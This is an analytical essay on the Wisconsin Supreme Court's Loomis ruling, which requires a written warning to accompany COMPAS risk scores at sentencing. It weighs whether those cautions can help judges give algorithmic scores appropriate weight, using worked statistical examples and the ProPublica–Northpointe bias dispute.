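# Written warnings as a safeguard for judges who use algorithmic risk scores

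## The Loomis ruling and the warning it requires

A risk assessment tool uses statistics to score how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date, based on what people with similar records went on to do. American corrections agencies began using such tools as early as 1923 to plan supervision after conviction, according to *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* by Wall, Blanco and colleagues, which the federal government filed in 2017. Judges now see the scores too, at bail hearings, where they decide whether to release someone before trial, and at sentencing.

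Wisconsin uses COMPAS, a proprietary risk and needs tool made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. Writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) held that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing even though neither the judge nor the defendant can see how the tool computes them. The court required that a written warning about the tool's weaknesses accompany the score. Lawyers and researchers have argued ever since about whether such a warning can be the safeguard the court intended.

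The judge receives the score as an attachment to the presentence report, the background report that a corrections officer prepares on a person awaiting sentence. Most defendants plead guilty, so there is no trial to inform the judge. In those cases, the report supplies most of the judge's information, according to *State v. Loomis*, an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*.

### What a risk score measures

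Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, of whom 400 later reoffend. The base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends, is 40%. The tool labels 450 people high risk, and 270 of them reoffend while 180 do not. Its predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, which is 270 out of 450, or 60%. Its false positive rate is the share of the 600 people who do not reoffend whom the tool labelled high risk, which is 180 out of 600, or 30%. Both figures are accurate, so a defender of the tool can correctly cite one and a critic the other.

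The predictive value also changes with the share of people who reoffend, even if the false positive rate stays the same. In a place where only 200 people in 1,000 reoffend, the same tool, catching the same proportion of reoffenders and mislabeling the same proportion of everyone else, would label 375 people high risk, of whom 135 would reoffend. The false positive rate would still be 30%, but the predictive value would drop to 36%.

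Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates, so that about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% reoffend. If the invented tool gave judges a 60% chance of reoffending for everyone labeled "high risk", it would be well calibrated where the base rate is 40% and badly calibrated where it is 20%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented tool has only two labels, and if ties count as half, its AUC is about 0.69 in both places. A respectable AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that "high risk" means the same thing in Wisconsin as elsewhere.

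The predictive validity figures for COMPAS before the court were middling. The state cited a primer that put them between 0.50 and 0.73. A 2010 California study found 0.70, the conventional standard, for the general recidivism scale and a lower figure for the violence scale. If these are AUCs, as such figures usually are, they range from no better than guessing to moderately good. In a footnote, Bradley also cited "higher scores" for internal consistency and retest reliability. Those scores measure whether the items on a scale correlate with one another and whether the tool gives the same result when repeated, and a tool can do well on both while predicting poorly.

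ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had found that COMPAS's false positive rate, the rate at which it wrongly labelled defendants as future criminals, was twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

### The guilty plea, the scores and the sentence

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis was the driver and charged him with five counts. He denied any part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors agreed to dismiss the other three charges but have them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the crimes the defendant pleaded guilty to.

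The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. It showed Loomis's pretrial risk, general recidivism risk and violent recidivism risk as bars on a scale of one to ten, and all three were high.

Loomis's presentence report already contained a caution of sorts, which his lawyer, Michael Rosenberg (2015), reproduced in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*. According to the caution, the tool predicts the general likelihood of reoffending among people with a similar history, and it helps identify people for treatment programmes and set conditions of supervision. Its scores are "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

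The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment had identified him as someone "at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", which he said suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Despite an instruction in the presentence report, the score entered the judge's decision, or at least the reasons he gave aloud.

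The state's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016) listed Horne's other reasons for the sentence: a nearly continuous record of serious offences, sporadic work, untreated drug problems and a refusal to take full responsibility. Horne also sentenced Loomis on the basis that he had at least been in the car during the shooting, which could have killed someone.

For fleeing the officer, Loomis received two years of confinement and two of extended supervision, which is served in the community after prison. For taking the car, he received four years of confinement and three of supervision, to run consecutively. The two sentences total six years of confinement and five of supervision. A judgment form published by the Wisconsin State Legislature uses "bifurcated sentence" to mean confinement plus extended supervision, so the figure to compare with the maximum is eleven years.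 The maximum for the two charges was seventeen years and six months, though some summaries, including Cane's *State v. Loomis* on the study site Quimbee, describe his sentence as the maximum. The state's brief gives a total of sixteen and a half years, apparently because it includes a term that Horne imposed at the same hearing in a separate case.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and in January 2015 the defense called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist. Thompson testified that COMPAS was designed for allocating corrections resources, and that a court using it to decide whether to imprison someone ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating the danger that person posed. He said the judge did not know how the tool compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. He added that if 95% of defendants who go to trial are found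 guilty, nobody would skip a particular defendant's trial on the ground that he is 95% likely to be guilty. On cross-examination, he accepted that all the information COMPAS measures is relevant to sentencing, and that courts could use the tool to identify treatment needs. The state called no witnesses. Judge Horne denied the motion, and the court of appeals passed the constitutional questions to the state supreme court.

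### The three due process claims

Rosenberg argued that using COMPAS at sentencing violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because it denied Loomis a sentence based on accurate information, denied him an individualized sentence, and counted his gender against him.

The accuracy claim was based on the secrecy of COMPAS's method. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that rested partly on confidential passages of a presentence report, and a Wisconsin appeals court later extended the principle to lesser penalties. Rosenberg compared a COMPAS score to a presentence report from which the defendant may read only the final recommendation. Bradley found the analogy imperfect because Loomis had the same pages as the judge. They included 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as his number of prior arrests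 (twelve), and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the score was wrong.

This addresses only the inputs, but Loomis objected to the formula. A defendant who can prove that he has eleven prior arrests rather than twelve still cannot prove that the tool gives arrests too much weight, because he does not know what weight it gives them. Wall and colleagues, writing for the federal government, thought the Wisconsin court had reached the right result, but they conceded that a secret scoring method creates the possibility of a "flawed actuarial approach that a defendant cannot effectively counter". They thought the problem was harmless in Loomis's case because the score had not affected how severe his sentence was.

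Bradley also left open the question of the tool's accuracy after reviewing the studies. New York had found the tool satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while the state's 2010 study found it reliable though imperfect. Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study. The court declined to choose between these findings, saying in a footnote that it was in no position to evaluate the science, and instead turned them into cautions for trial judges.

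Loomis's claim about individualized sentencing started from the fact that COMPAS describes groups, which Northpointe's own guide for practitioners acknowledges. The Department of Corrections explains that a person who has never committed a violent offense can still score medium or high on the violence scale if he is young, is out of work, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision. Bradley agreed that a sentence would raise due process problems if the score were the determinative factor. But she thought that a score weighed with other evidence gave the court more complete information and so helped it fit the sentence to the person. She noted that the department expects its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and she expected judges to use similar discretion. The holding depends largely on that expectation, because the sentence is individualized through the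 judge's readiness to depart from the score.

On gender, Loomis relied on a 2010 decision of the same court that forbids sentencing a person on the basis of gender. Because the method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis said that being male raised his score. The state said the tool uses gender only for norming, which means setting the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk by comparison with a reference population, in this case other men. If the state was right, norming may have lowered his score, since men reoffend more often than women. Bradley did not resolve the disagreement. She reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, so including gender promotes accuracy and does not serve a discriminatory purpose. She added that Loomis had not shown that the judge actually relied on gender. The court did not decide whether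 this use of gender violates the equal protection clause, under which statistical generalisations about men and women are subject to a stricter test, because Loomis had not brought that claim.

### The limits and the warning

Although Loomis lost on all three claims, the court decided that only a restricted use of COMPAS was safe from constitutional challenge. Judges could properly use the scores for purposes such as diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative, assessing whether a person can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, and setting the terms of probation, supervision and responses to violations.

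Paragraph 98 of the opinion then bars judges from using risk scores to determine whether an offender is incarcerated or how severe the sentence is. The scores also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether a person can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. Paragraph 99 requires the judge to explain the factors, other than the COMPAS assessment, that independently support the sentence.

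These rules are hard to reconcile. For a defendant like Loomis, finding that he cannot be supervised safely in the community amounts to deciding to send him to prison. A judge may consider the score in making that finding, as long as it is not decisive, but may not use it to determine incarceration. The most natural way to reconcile the two rules is to read "determine" as "decide by itself". *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, an undated fact sheet from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, similarly states that the tool should not be the "sole or deciding factor". But on that reading, the ban on using scores to determine incarceration is much weaker than it sounds. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, who admired the opinion, told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence, or a sentence without prison, "much less likely".

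The written warning, which the court calls a "written advisement", must appear in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. It has to list the limits, and under paragraph 100 it should also give the judge five cautions:

- COMPAS is proprietary, and on that ground outsiders cannot learn how it weighs factors or determines scores.
- Because the scores rest on group data, they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
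- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores "disproportionately classify minority offenders as having a higher risk of recidivism".
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a cross-validation study (a test of the tool on fresh data) for a Wisconsin population. Agencies must constantly monitor risk tools and re-norm them as populations and subpopulations change.
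- COMPAS's developers did not build it for sentencing. They meant it for the Department of Corrections' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

Accounts of the ruling sometimes mention four warnings instead of five because paragraph 66, which deals only with accuracy, has a shorter list. That list includes the need for re-norming as a separate item and leaves out the points about group data and the tool's original purpose.

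In paragraph 101, Bradley described the cautions as those known "in the present moment" and called for regular updates as some become more relevant and others less. For example, once someone completes the missing Wisconsin study, the caution about its absence should be removed or the warning should explain the results. She did not say who should make the changes or how often. The corrections department was already working on the tool and had issued a notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (Hoy, 2016), six months before the ruling.

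The court was concerned that a judge might give the score undue weight. Bradley wrote in paragraph 66 that information about the tool's limits will let courts "better assess the accuracy of the assessment and the appropriate weight" to give it. Paragraph 105 concludes that by helping judges weigh the scores, the cautions end up "circumventing potential due process violations". This reasoning assumes that a judge will read the warning, understand what it implies for the score in front of him, and adjust his estimate by roughly the right amount. The court cited no evidence for these assumptions, and critics soon objected that the warning doesn't specify how far to discount the score.

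### Why the sentence stood

Horne sentenced Loomis in August 2013 without the five cautions, which the supreme court wrote almost three years later. Bradley acknowledged this but upheld the sentence.

She reasoned that Horne knew the limits, or most of them, because the presentence report had told him that the scores were not meant to determine severity or incarceration. She treated the rule against determinative use as a corollary of what he had already read. The cautions are meant partly to prevent undue weight, and she concluded from the record that he had given the score "little or no weight". The main evidence was Horne's own account at the hearing in January 2015, where he said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate conclusions he had reached from the ordinary sentencing factors, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". In the fuller extracts that Wall and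 colleagues quote, he called the score "simply corroborative".

The judge's explanation may well be true. The offence was serious, Loomis's record was long, and his own lawyer acknowledged at oral argument that he would not be challenging the same sentence if COMPAS had not been mentioned. But the explanation is weak evidence of how much weight the score carried, because the judge gave it nearly seventeen months after the decision, in answer to a motion that accused him of error. At sentencing, he had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The court of appeals had read him as relying on the assessment and, according to Rosenberg, noted that the state had by then abandoned its argument that he did not.

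The outcome also meant that the new safeguard did not affect Loomis's own sentence, and the court never had to ask whether reading the five cautions would change how a judge treats a high score. If a judge's later assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the score is enough to uphold it, a defendant will find it difficult to show on appeal that the score received too much weight.

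### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but objected that the majority used "rely" and "consider" interchangeably. The court of appeals had asked whether due process forbids judges to *rely* on COMPAS, and Bradley's majority opinion answered that they may *consider* it. Citing a 1974 Webster's dictionary, Roggensack wrote that to rely on something is "to be dependent" on it or to place full confidence in it, while to consider it is to observe, contemplate or weigh it. She concluded that a court may weigh a COMPAS score along with many other factors, but would violate due process if it depended on the score for the sentence.

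Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it is clear at the extremes. A judge who imprisons a defendant because of a "high" bar has relied on the score, while one who notes the bar but would have passed the same sentence anyway has only considered it. The distinction is harder to apply when a judge is torn between probation and prison and decides between them because of the score. The judge has weighed the score with other factors, as Roggensack allows, yet the sentence depends on it. If she meant to forbid that, judges may look at the scores only when they make no difference, and it is not obvious why anyone should produce them. If she meant only that a score must not be the sole basis for a sentence, her rule comes close to the majority's own limit on determinative use. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a separate concurrence, would have required judges to discuss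 the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

When Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court, Wisconsin's lawyers used wording very similar to Roggensack's. In *Brief in Opposition*, Schimel and Tseytlin (2017) framed the question as whether a court violates due process when it "considers—but does not base the sentence upon" a risk assessment. The justices asked the federal government for its view. Wall and colleagues replied that risk scores at sentencing raise new constitutional questions that might one day deserve the Court's attention, but that Loomis's was the wrong case because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes and any error had probably not affected the sentence. They added that a different use of a secret tool might well raise due process concerns, for example if the score fed into a sentencing matrix or set a presumptive prison term. The Court declined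 to hear the case on June 26, 2017, according to its docket.

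## What the warning tells a judge and what it leaves out

When the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, Wisconsin's warning stayed in force, and with it the assumption that a judge who reads the cautions will give the score roughly the weight it deserves. People who attack or defend the warning often have different standards in mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make a broader complaint about research on AI-assisted judging: its authors start from such different concepts and assumptions that it is hard to assess what anyone knows. So it helps to fix a standard first. A warning is an adequate safeguard if four things are true:

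- The judge notices it.
- The judge understands it.
- It moves the weight she gives the score in the right direction and by about the right amount.
- A court reviewing the sentence can check that it did.

A judge can notice and understand every caution in the warning and still not know what to do with the score. She can also weigh the score correctly without leaving any evidence that she did.

The law may require much less. Bradley held that a judge who considers a COMPAS score "with an awareness of the limitations and cautions" does not violate due process. A defendant who claims the judge relied on something improper must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and Chief Justice Roggensack added that appeal courts start from a "strong presumption of reasonability" in the sentencing judge's favour. Under those rules, notice is most of what the law requires, and a warning could satisfy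 it without changing any defendant's sentence. Even a warning that led every judge to give the score the right weight would not satisfy someone who thinks, as Loomis did, that due process entitles a defendant to see the formula.

### The Harvard comment's argument

*State v. Loomis*, an unsigned *Harvard Law Review* comment, argues that the warning is unlikely to create "meaningful judicial skepticism" for three reasons. First, the warning does not indicate how strong the criticisms of COMPAS are. Second, judges cannot fill that gap themselves, because the method is secret, there are few studies, and most judges are unlikely to understand the tools. Third, judges are under pressure to use the scores, both from endorsements such as the Model Penal Code's and from state laws that require risk assessments. There is psychological pressure too, because people tend to give expert-looking numbers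 more weight than other evidence and to anchor on a number they have already seen.

The premises support one another. A judge who knew the research could make up for a vague warning, so the argument depends on the claim that judges don't know it. The claim about pressure covers the possibility that a judge who knew exactly how far to discount the score still might not do it.

The conclusion is only about too little scepticism, but a warning without numbers could just as easily produce too much. The commentator concedes that judges might discount the scores too far and fail to identify low-risk offenders. Low scores carry the same warning, so a judge who distrusts one may imprison a defendant who would otherwise have avoided prison. Only the claim about pressure gives a reason to expect judges to err mostly by trusting the tool too much.

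### How much a high score should count

The warning leaves out how much a high score should change a judge's estimate of risk, and the right amount varies a lot. Suppose a judge has read the file and puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 30%. As odds, that is 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If a high score is twice as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't, it doubles the odds to 0.86, and the probability rises to 46%. If a high score is only 1.4 times as common among reoffenders, the odds rise to 0.6 and the probability to 37.5%. A judge torn between probation and prison could choose differently at 46% than at 37.5%.

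The right multiplier depends on the tool's accuracy and on how much of the score's information the judge has already used. Bradley noted that COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge already has. Justice Abrahamson cited a study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model with just four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If the judge's 30% already reflects the defendant's age and record, the score may add very little, and a judge who doubles the odds counts the same arrests twice.

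A judge who learns only that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether 46% or 37.5% is closer to the truth. According to the Harvard comment, judges who don't know how strong the criticisms are cannot calibrate their reading of COMPAS "at all", which is a slight overstatement. If the right figure is 37.5% and an unwarned judge would have gone to 46%, any discount that leaves her between 29% and 46% is an improvement. Even ignoring the score and staying at 30% is slightly better than taking it at face value. But if 46% was right, every discount makes her estimate worse, and ignoring the score leaves her estimate sixteen percentage points too low. She could split the difference at about 42%, but only if she knew that the plausible multipliers run from 1.4 to 2, and the warning doesn't give a range.

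### What a judge could do with each caution

The court took the idea of warning judges partly from Cecelia Klingele, a University of Wisconsin law professor. She had written that people in criminal justice are likely to misuse risk tools unless someone makes them "fully aware of the limits". The five cautions vary a good deal in how fully they inform judges of those limits.

The method is a trade secret, which is not evidence that the score is wrong. Anyone who has the scores and the later arrest records can test the tool without the formula, as ProPublica did. But secrecy stops the judge from correcting for overlap, because she doesn't know how much of a "high" score comes from arrests she has already counted. In Northpointe's guide, quoted in Katherine Freeman's *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016), the violence score is the sum of age, age at arrest, history of violence, vocational education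 and history of non-compliance, each multiplied by a weight. The guide shows every weight only as the letter *w*. On the day of the ruling, the law professor Danielle Citron objected in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that hidden weights make a score hard for the defence to challenge. They also make it hard for a judge to adjust the score for an unusual record.

The caution that COMPAS may disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk suggests the direction of the error but not its size, though the court had figures available. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, which Freeman reports, COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of the white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled 28% of the black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants low risk. (Freeman describes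 the second pair of figures as shares of the people labelled low risk, but ProPublica calculated them as shares of the people who reoffended.) The higher-risk label was therefore about 1.6 times as common among black reoffenders as among black non-reoffenders, and about 2.2 times as common among white reoffenders as among white non-reoffenders. If a judge had put a defendant's chance of reoffending at 30% before seeing the label, a higher-risk label should raise that estimate to about 41% if the defendant is black and 49% if he is white.

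These multipliers are rough, since they ignore the overlap with the file and come from another state, but they show what the judge would need. The obvious way to act on the caution is to discount high scores for black defendants only, but defendants have a due process right not to be sentenced in reliance on race, as Roggensack pointed out in the same case. If the judge instead discounts everyone's score, she probably makes her estimates for white defendants less accurate. Bradley's opinion mentions ProPublica's finding that white defendants were more likely to be wrongly flagged as low risk, but the court left that part of the analysis out of the warning.

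To use the caution about the national sample, a judge has to know that a COMPAS score is a rank. According to Freeman, an 8 means that the person scored above 70% of a norm group and below the top 20%, and 8 to 10 counts as high. About three in ten members of the norm group are therefore "high", regardless of how many reoffended. Northpointe assembled its norm groups from more than 30,000 assessments at prisons, jails, parole offices and probation offices across the country between January 2004 and November 2005. Northpointe concedes in its guide that if the norm group was mostly low-risk, people with high scores might not actually be high-risk.

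A careful reader would conclude that "high" might mean something different in La Crosse, but couldn't tell whether it overstates or understates the danger there. That depends on whether Wisconsin defendants reoffend less or more often than people in the sample with the same scores. The caution itself may have been somewhat inaccurate. Freeman writes that Northpointe adjusts the norm group to each agency's state, and Wisconsin's corrections department had been working on its own norming before the ruling.

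The caution that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing is more useful to a judge than cautions about accuracy, because it mainly concerns whether the score is relevant. A sentence also serves to punish and deter, and the chance of a future crime has no bearing on how much blame someone deserves for a past one. Bradley called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence. She thought it better suited to decisions about reporting requirements, drug testing, electronic monitoring and treatment. A judge can follow this without knowing any statistics, by ignoring the score when deciding how long the sentence should be and considering it when setting the conditions of supervision.

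### Groups and individuals

The remaining caution is that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. This sounds like a reason to distrust any statistical score, however accurate. The underlying difficulty is that scientists study groups, while a court has to decide about one person. Lawyers call this the group-to-individual problem, or G2i, a label that David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin used in 2014.

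Three psychologists, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke, had already argued on statistical grounds that such tools can't estimate an individual's risk precisely. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Of the 116 people in the fifth category, 35% became violent again. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for that group. To get an interval for an individual, the psychologists used the same formula with a sample size of 1 instead of 116, and got 3% to 91%. They concluded that the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. When critics objected, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, again asked how precisely the tools estimate risk in individual cases, given that the tools inform "life-and-death decisions".

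The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, replied that the argument confuses several different quantities. Each person has an outcome: he reoffends or he doesn't. Each person may also have a risk of his own, which nobody observes. The group's risk is the average of its members' risks:

R(group) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

A group's average risk can be 35% because everyone in it has a 35% risk, or because 35 people in every 100 are certain to reoffend and the other 65 are certain not to. A researcher needs data or assumptions about how members of the group differ to say how widely their individual risks are spread, and putting a 1 into the formula doesn't provide them.

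A card game that Hart and colleagues used as an illustration shows the mistake more clearly than the crime data. A player draws one card and wins unless it is a diamond, so his chance of winning is exactly 75%. With a sample size of 1, the formula gives an interval of 12% to 99%. But there is no doubt about how many diamonds the deck holds. The player is uncertain about which card he will draw, which is a different kind of uncertainty.

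People can make sensible decisions without being able to predict an individual outcome. Imrey and Dawid point out that we cannot predict a coin flip even though we know the odds perfectly, and that if there were a 50% chance of an attempted murder next week, we would at least consider protecting someone. Douglas Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, imagines two sisters betting on whether the next penny from a jar came from the Denver mint, with draws that match the published reoffending data. After 111 draws from one jar, one sister would pay up to 17 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next penny is from Denver. Although she has only group data, it is useful for betting on a single penny.

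The critics of Hart and colleagues are right about the statistics, so the caution about groups is not a reason to lower every score. If a tool is well calibrated and 35% of people with a certain score reoffend, then 35% is the best estimate for someone about whom the judge knows nothing else, and lowering it would make her less accurate on average. The caution also applies to evidence other than COMPAS scores, since a judge who treats twelve prior arrests as a sign of danger is reasoning from what people with long records tend to do. None of this vindicates COMPAS, which was not among the tools in dispute, and Imrey and Dawid take no position on how courts should use risk scores.

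More narrowly, the caution gives the judge a reason to look for facts that the tool ignores, and these can raise the estimate as well as lower it. Imrey and Dawid say the group figure can reasonably apply to people "for whom no further relevant information is known", and a sentencing judge usually knows much more. She might know that the defendant has since had a disabling stroke, or that he has threatened a witness. In Mossman's story, the other sister has heard how the mix of pennies changed over the years, so she would offer more than 17 cents for the same ticket.

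The caution could also express a moral objection. Someone might think it unfair to lengthen a man's sentence because of what similar men did, even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated. In that case, the judge should keep the score out of the decision about severity altogether, not just give it slightly less weight. The court's limits on use already require roughly that. The judge cannot tell from the caution's wording which meaning the court intended.

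### Conflicting instructions

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents and found that 14, including the *Loomis* ruling, treat human discretion as the protection against a flawed algorithm. He objects that *Loomis* gives judges "conflicting guidance". The court praised risk tools as reliable and accurate, then warned that they may be full of errors and biases. It wanted scores to improve sentencing, then upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the score had made no difference to it. Green argues that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no point in using one that may not change any.

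Green's objection is too strong as a charge of outright contradiction. A tool can be both useful and flawed, as most medical tests are. A score can also tip a borderline case without settling it alone, and the court allowed scores to affect conditions such as drug testing and electronic monitoring. The objection is stronger when applied to how much weight a judge should give the score. The court ruled out decisive weight, and the cautions suggest that judges should discount the score, but the court let judges choose anything between no weight and decisive weight. That range includes both the judge in the earlier example who moves from 30% to 31% and the one who moves to 46%.

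Green doubts that the instructions are coherent, while Freeman doubts that any instruction would work. She calls the cautions "mere warning labels" and argues that automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite signs that it is wrong, makes them useless. She compares them to telling jurors to disregard something they have already heard. She quotes a 1978 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Rodriguez*, in which the court said that one "cannot unring a bell" and cannot throw a skunk into the jury box and tell the jury not to smell it.

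The comparison is imperfect because the jurors in such cases must forget something they should never have heard, while a Wisconsin judge may consider the score and, with the warning in the same report, only has to weigh it properly. Freeman also offers thin evidence for her claim that judges consistently give technological evidence extra weight. She cites an article about a fire drill in which people followed a robot away from the marked exits. A judge with a file and time to think is in a very different situation from people in a simulated emergency, although the worry may still be justified.

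### What can be said for the warning

The best defence of the warning is that it reaches every defendant who has a COMPAS score and adds only a paragraph to a report that someone has to write anyway. Loomis needed an expert witness to raise the tool's purpose and its unknown comparison group. Most defendants have no such witness, and Freeman herself stresses that they lack the resources to investigate the tool. After the ruling, any defence lawyer can make both points by reading from the presentence report, with the state's highest court as the authority. A prosecutor who calls the score a factor in the appropriate sentence, as Loomis's did, now has to explain away the warning attached to it.

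Green argues that promises of human oversight create a false sense of security, which leads courts and agencies to adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to examine or reject. If the Wisconsin justices doubted COMPAS's accuracy, he says, they should have kept it away from judges until it improved. This is a fair objection to the court's decision, in which the warning helped to justify admitting the score. The objection is much weaker in a state where judges would see the scores with or without a warning.

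The warning helps reviewing courts least. If a judge names other factors supporting the sentence, the transcript may not show whether the judge studied the cautions or skipped them. Partly for this reason, Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool on the record, so that appeal courts would have something to review. Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, propose preserving a snapshot of the algorithm and the data it used whenever an AI system produces a risk assessment. A court could then check how the system arrived at the score, but not how much the score influenced the judge.

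The missing information about strength is easier to fix, because Bradley called for regular updates and her reasoning doesn't rule out numbers. An updated caution could give the share of Wisconsin defendants with a given score who reoffended within two years, separately for black and white defendants, and compare it with what a judge could have predicted from age and prior arrests alone. The Harvard comment's complaint about missing strength is therefore a good objection to the text the court wrote in 2016, but not to written warnings in general. With those figures, a judge who knew how to combine them with the rest of the file could at least begin to choose between 37.5% and 46%.

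## Whether judges can evaluate a risk tool

Wisconsin's warning contains no such figures, so a judge who wants to know how much a high score should count has to find and evaluate the research herself. The Harvard comment on *Loomis* expresses doubt that most judges can do this. Its reasons concern both judges' abilities and the conditions they work in, such as the secrecy of the method, and evidence for one kind of reason isn't always evidence for the other.

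### What the Wisconsin justices understood

The supreme court conceded a version of the point in footnote 29, where Bradley declined to evaluate the research on COMPAS and said the opinion did not endorse any study, whether critical or supportive. Yet her defence of the warning assumes that hearing about the same disputed research will help trial judges assess a score's accuracy, even though they usually have less time and less help than a supreme court justice.

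The footnote may reflect the justices' view of an appeal court's role more than an inability to evaluate the tool. Appeal courts don't normally settle disputed facts, and only one expert had testified in the trial court. If so, a trial judge is better placed than the justices to evaluate a tool because she can hear witnesses, provided someone calls them.

Justice Abrahamson was blunter in her concurrence, writing that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool works, and the lawyers had few answers. Northpointe had asked to file an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) about the tool's history, accuracy and effectiveness. The court refused without giving a reason, and Abrahamson dissented from the refusal. She thought the court "needed all the help it could get" and noted that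 the majority used Northpointe's publications anyway. The justices could have allowed for the company's financial interest when reading its brief. In 1996 the court had accepted an amicus brief from the speaker of the State Assembly, who argued that a disputed law was constitutional.

The brief probably would not have revealed the secret formula, but it might have answered simpler questions, such as whether COMPAS uses gender only for norming, which the court never settled.

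Abrahamson's own summary of the research may illustrate the difficulty. She reported that a New York study found "71% accuracy" for the COMPAS recidivism scale. If that figure is an AUC, it measures how well the scale ranks people by risk, not the share of predictions that came true. Actual accuracy figures can also mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

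Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six bail tools, and another that found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for nine sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. But very few validation studies report calibration, so even a judge who read all the research might never learn how often people with a given score reoffend.

### The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe

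Bradley mentioned ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS and noted that Northpointe disputed it, but she didn't explain the disagreement. Following that dispute gives a fair idea of what a judge must understand to evaluate a risk tool.

For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where courts use the scores in setting bail, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of the people labelled likely to reoffend, 61% did, which the reporters described as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". But if the labels had been assigned by coin flip, the share of labelled people who reoffended would have matched the base rate, which was about 45%. Only 20% of the people labelled likely to commit a violent crime did so, and the reporters called the score "remarkably unreliable". Whether 20% is a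 poor result also depends on the base rate. If 20% of all defendants went on to commit a violent crime, the label would be worthless, but if 5% did, it would pick out people with four times the average risk.

ProPublica's main evidence of racial bias was that the false positive rate was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe defended the tool by pointing to its predictive value. About 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended, so the label meant much the same thing for both groups. Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica also wrote that the tool made mistakes at roughly the same rate for black and white defendants, "but in very different ways".

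Invented figures show how both sides can be right. Suppose the same tool scores two groups of 1,000 people.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| People flagged as high risk | 450 | 225 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 150 | 75 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 300 / 500 = 60% | 150 / 250 = 60% |
| Predictive value | 300 / 450 = 67% | 150 / 225 = 67% |
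| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 75 / 750 = 10% |

A flagged person in either group has a 67% chance of reoffending, which is the kind of equality Northpointe defended. But among people who will never reoffend, the tool flags 30% of the first group and only 10% of the second. ProPublica reported this kind of inequality.

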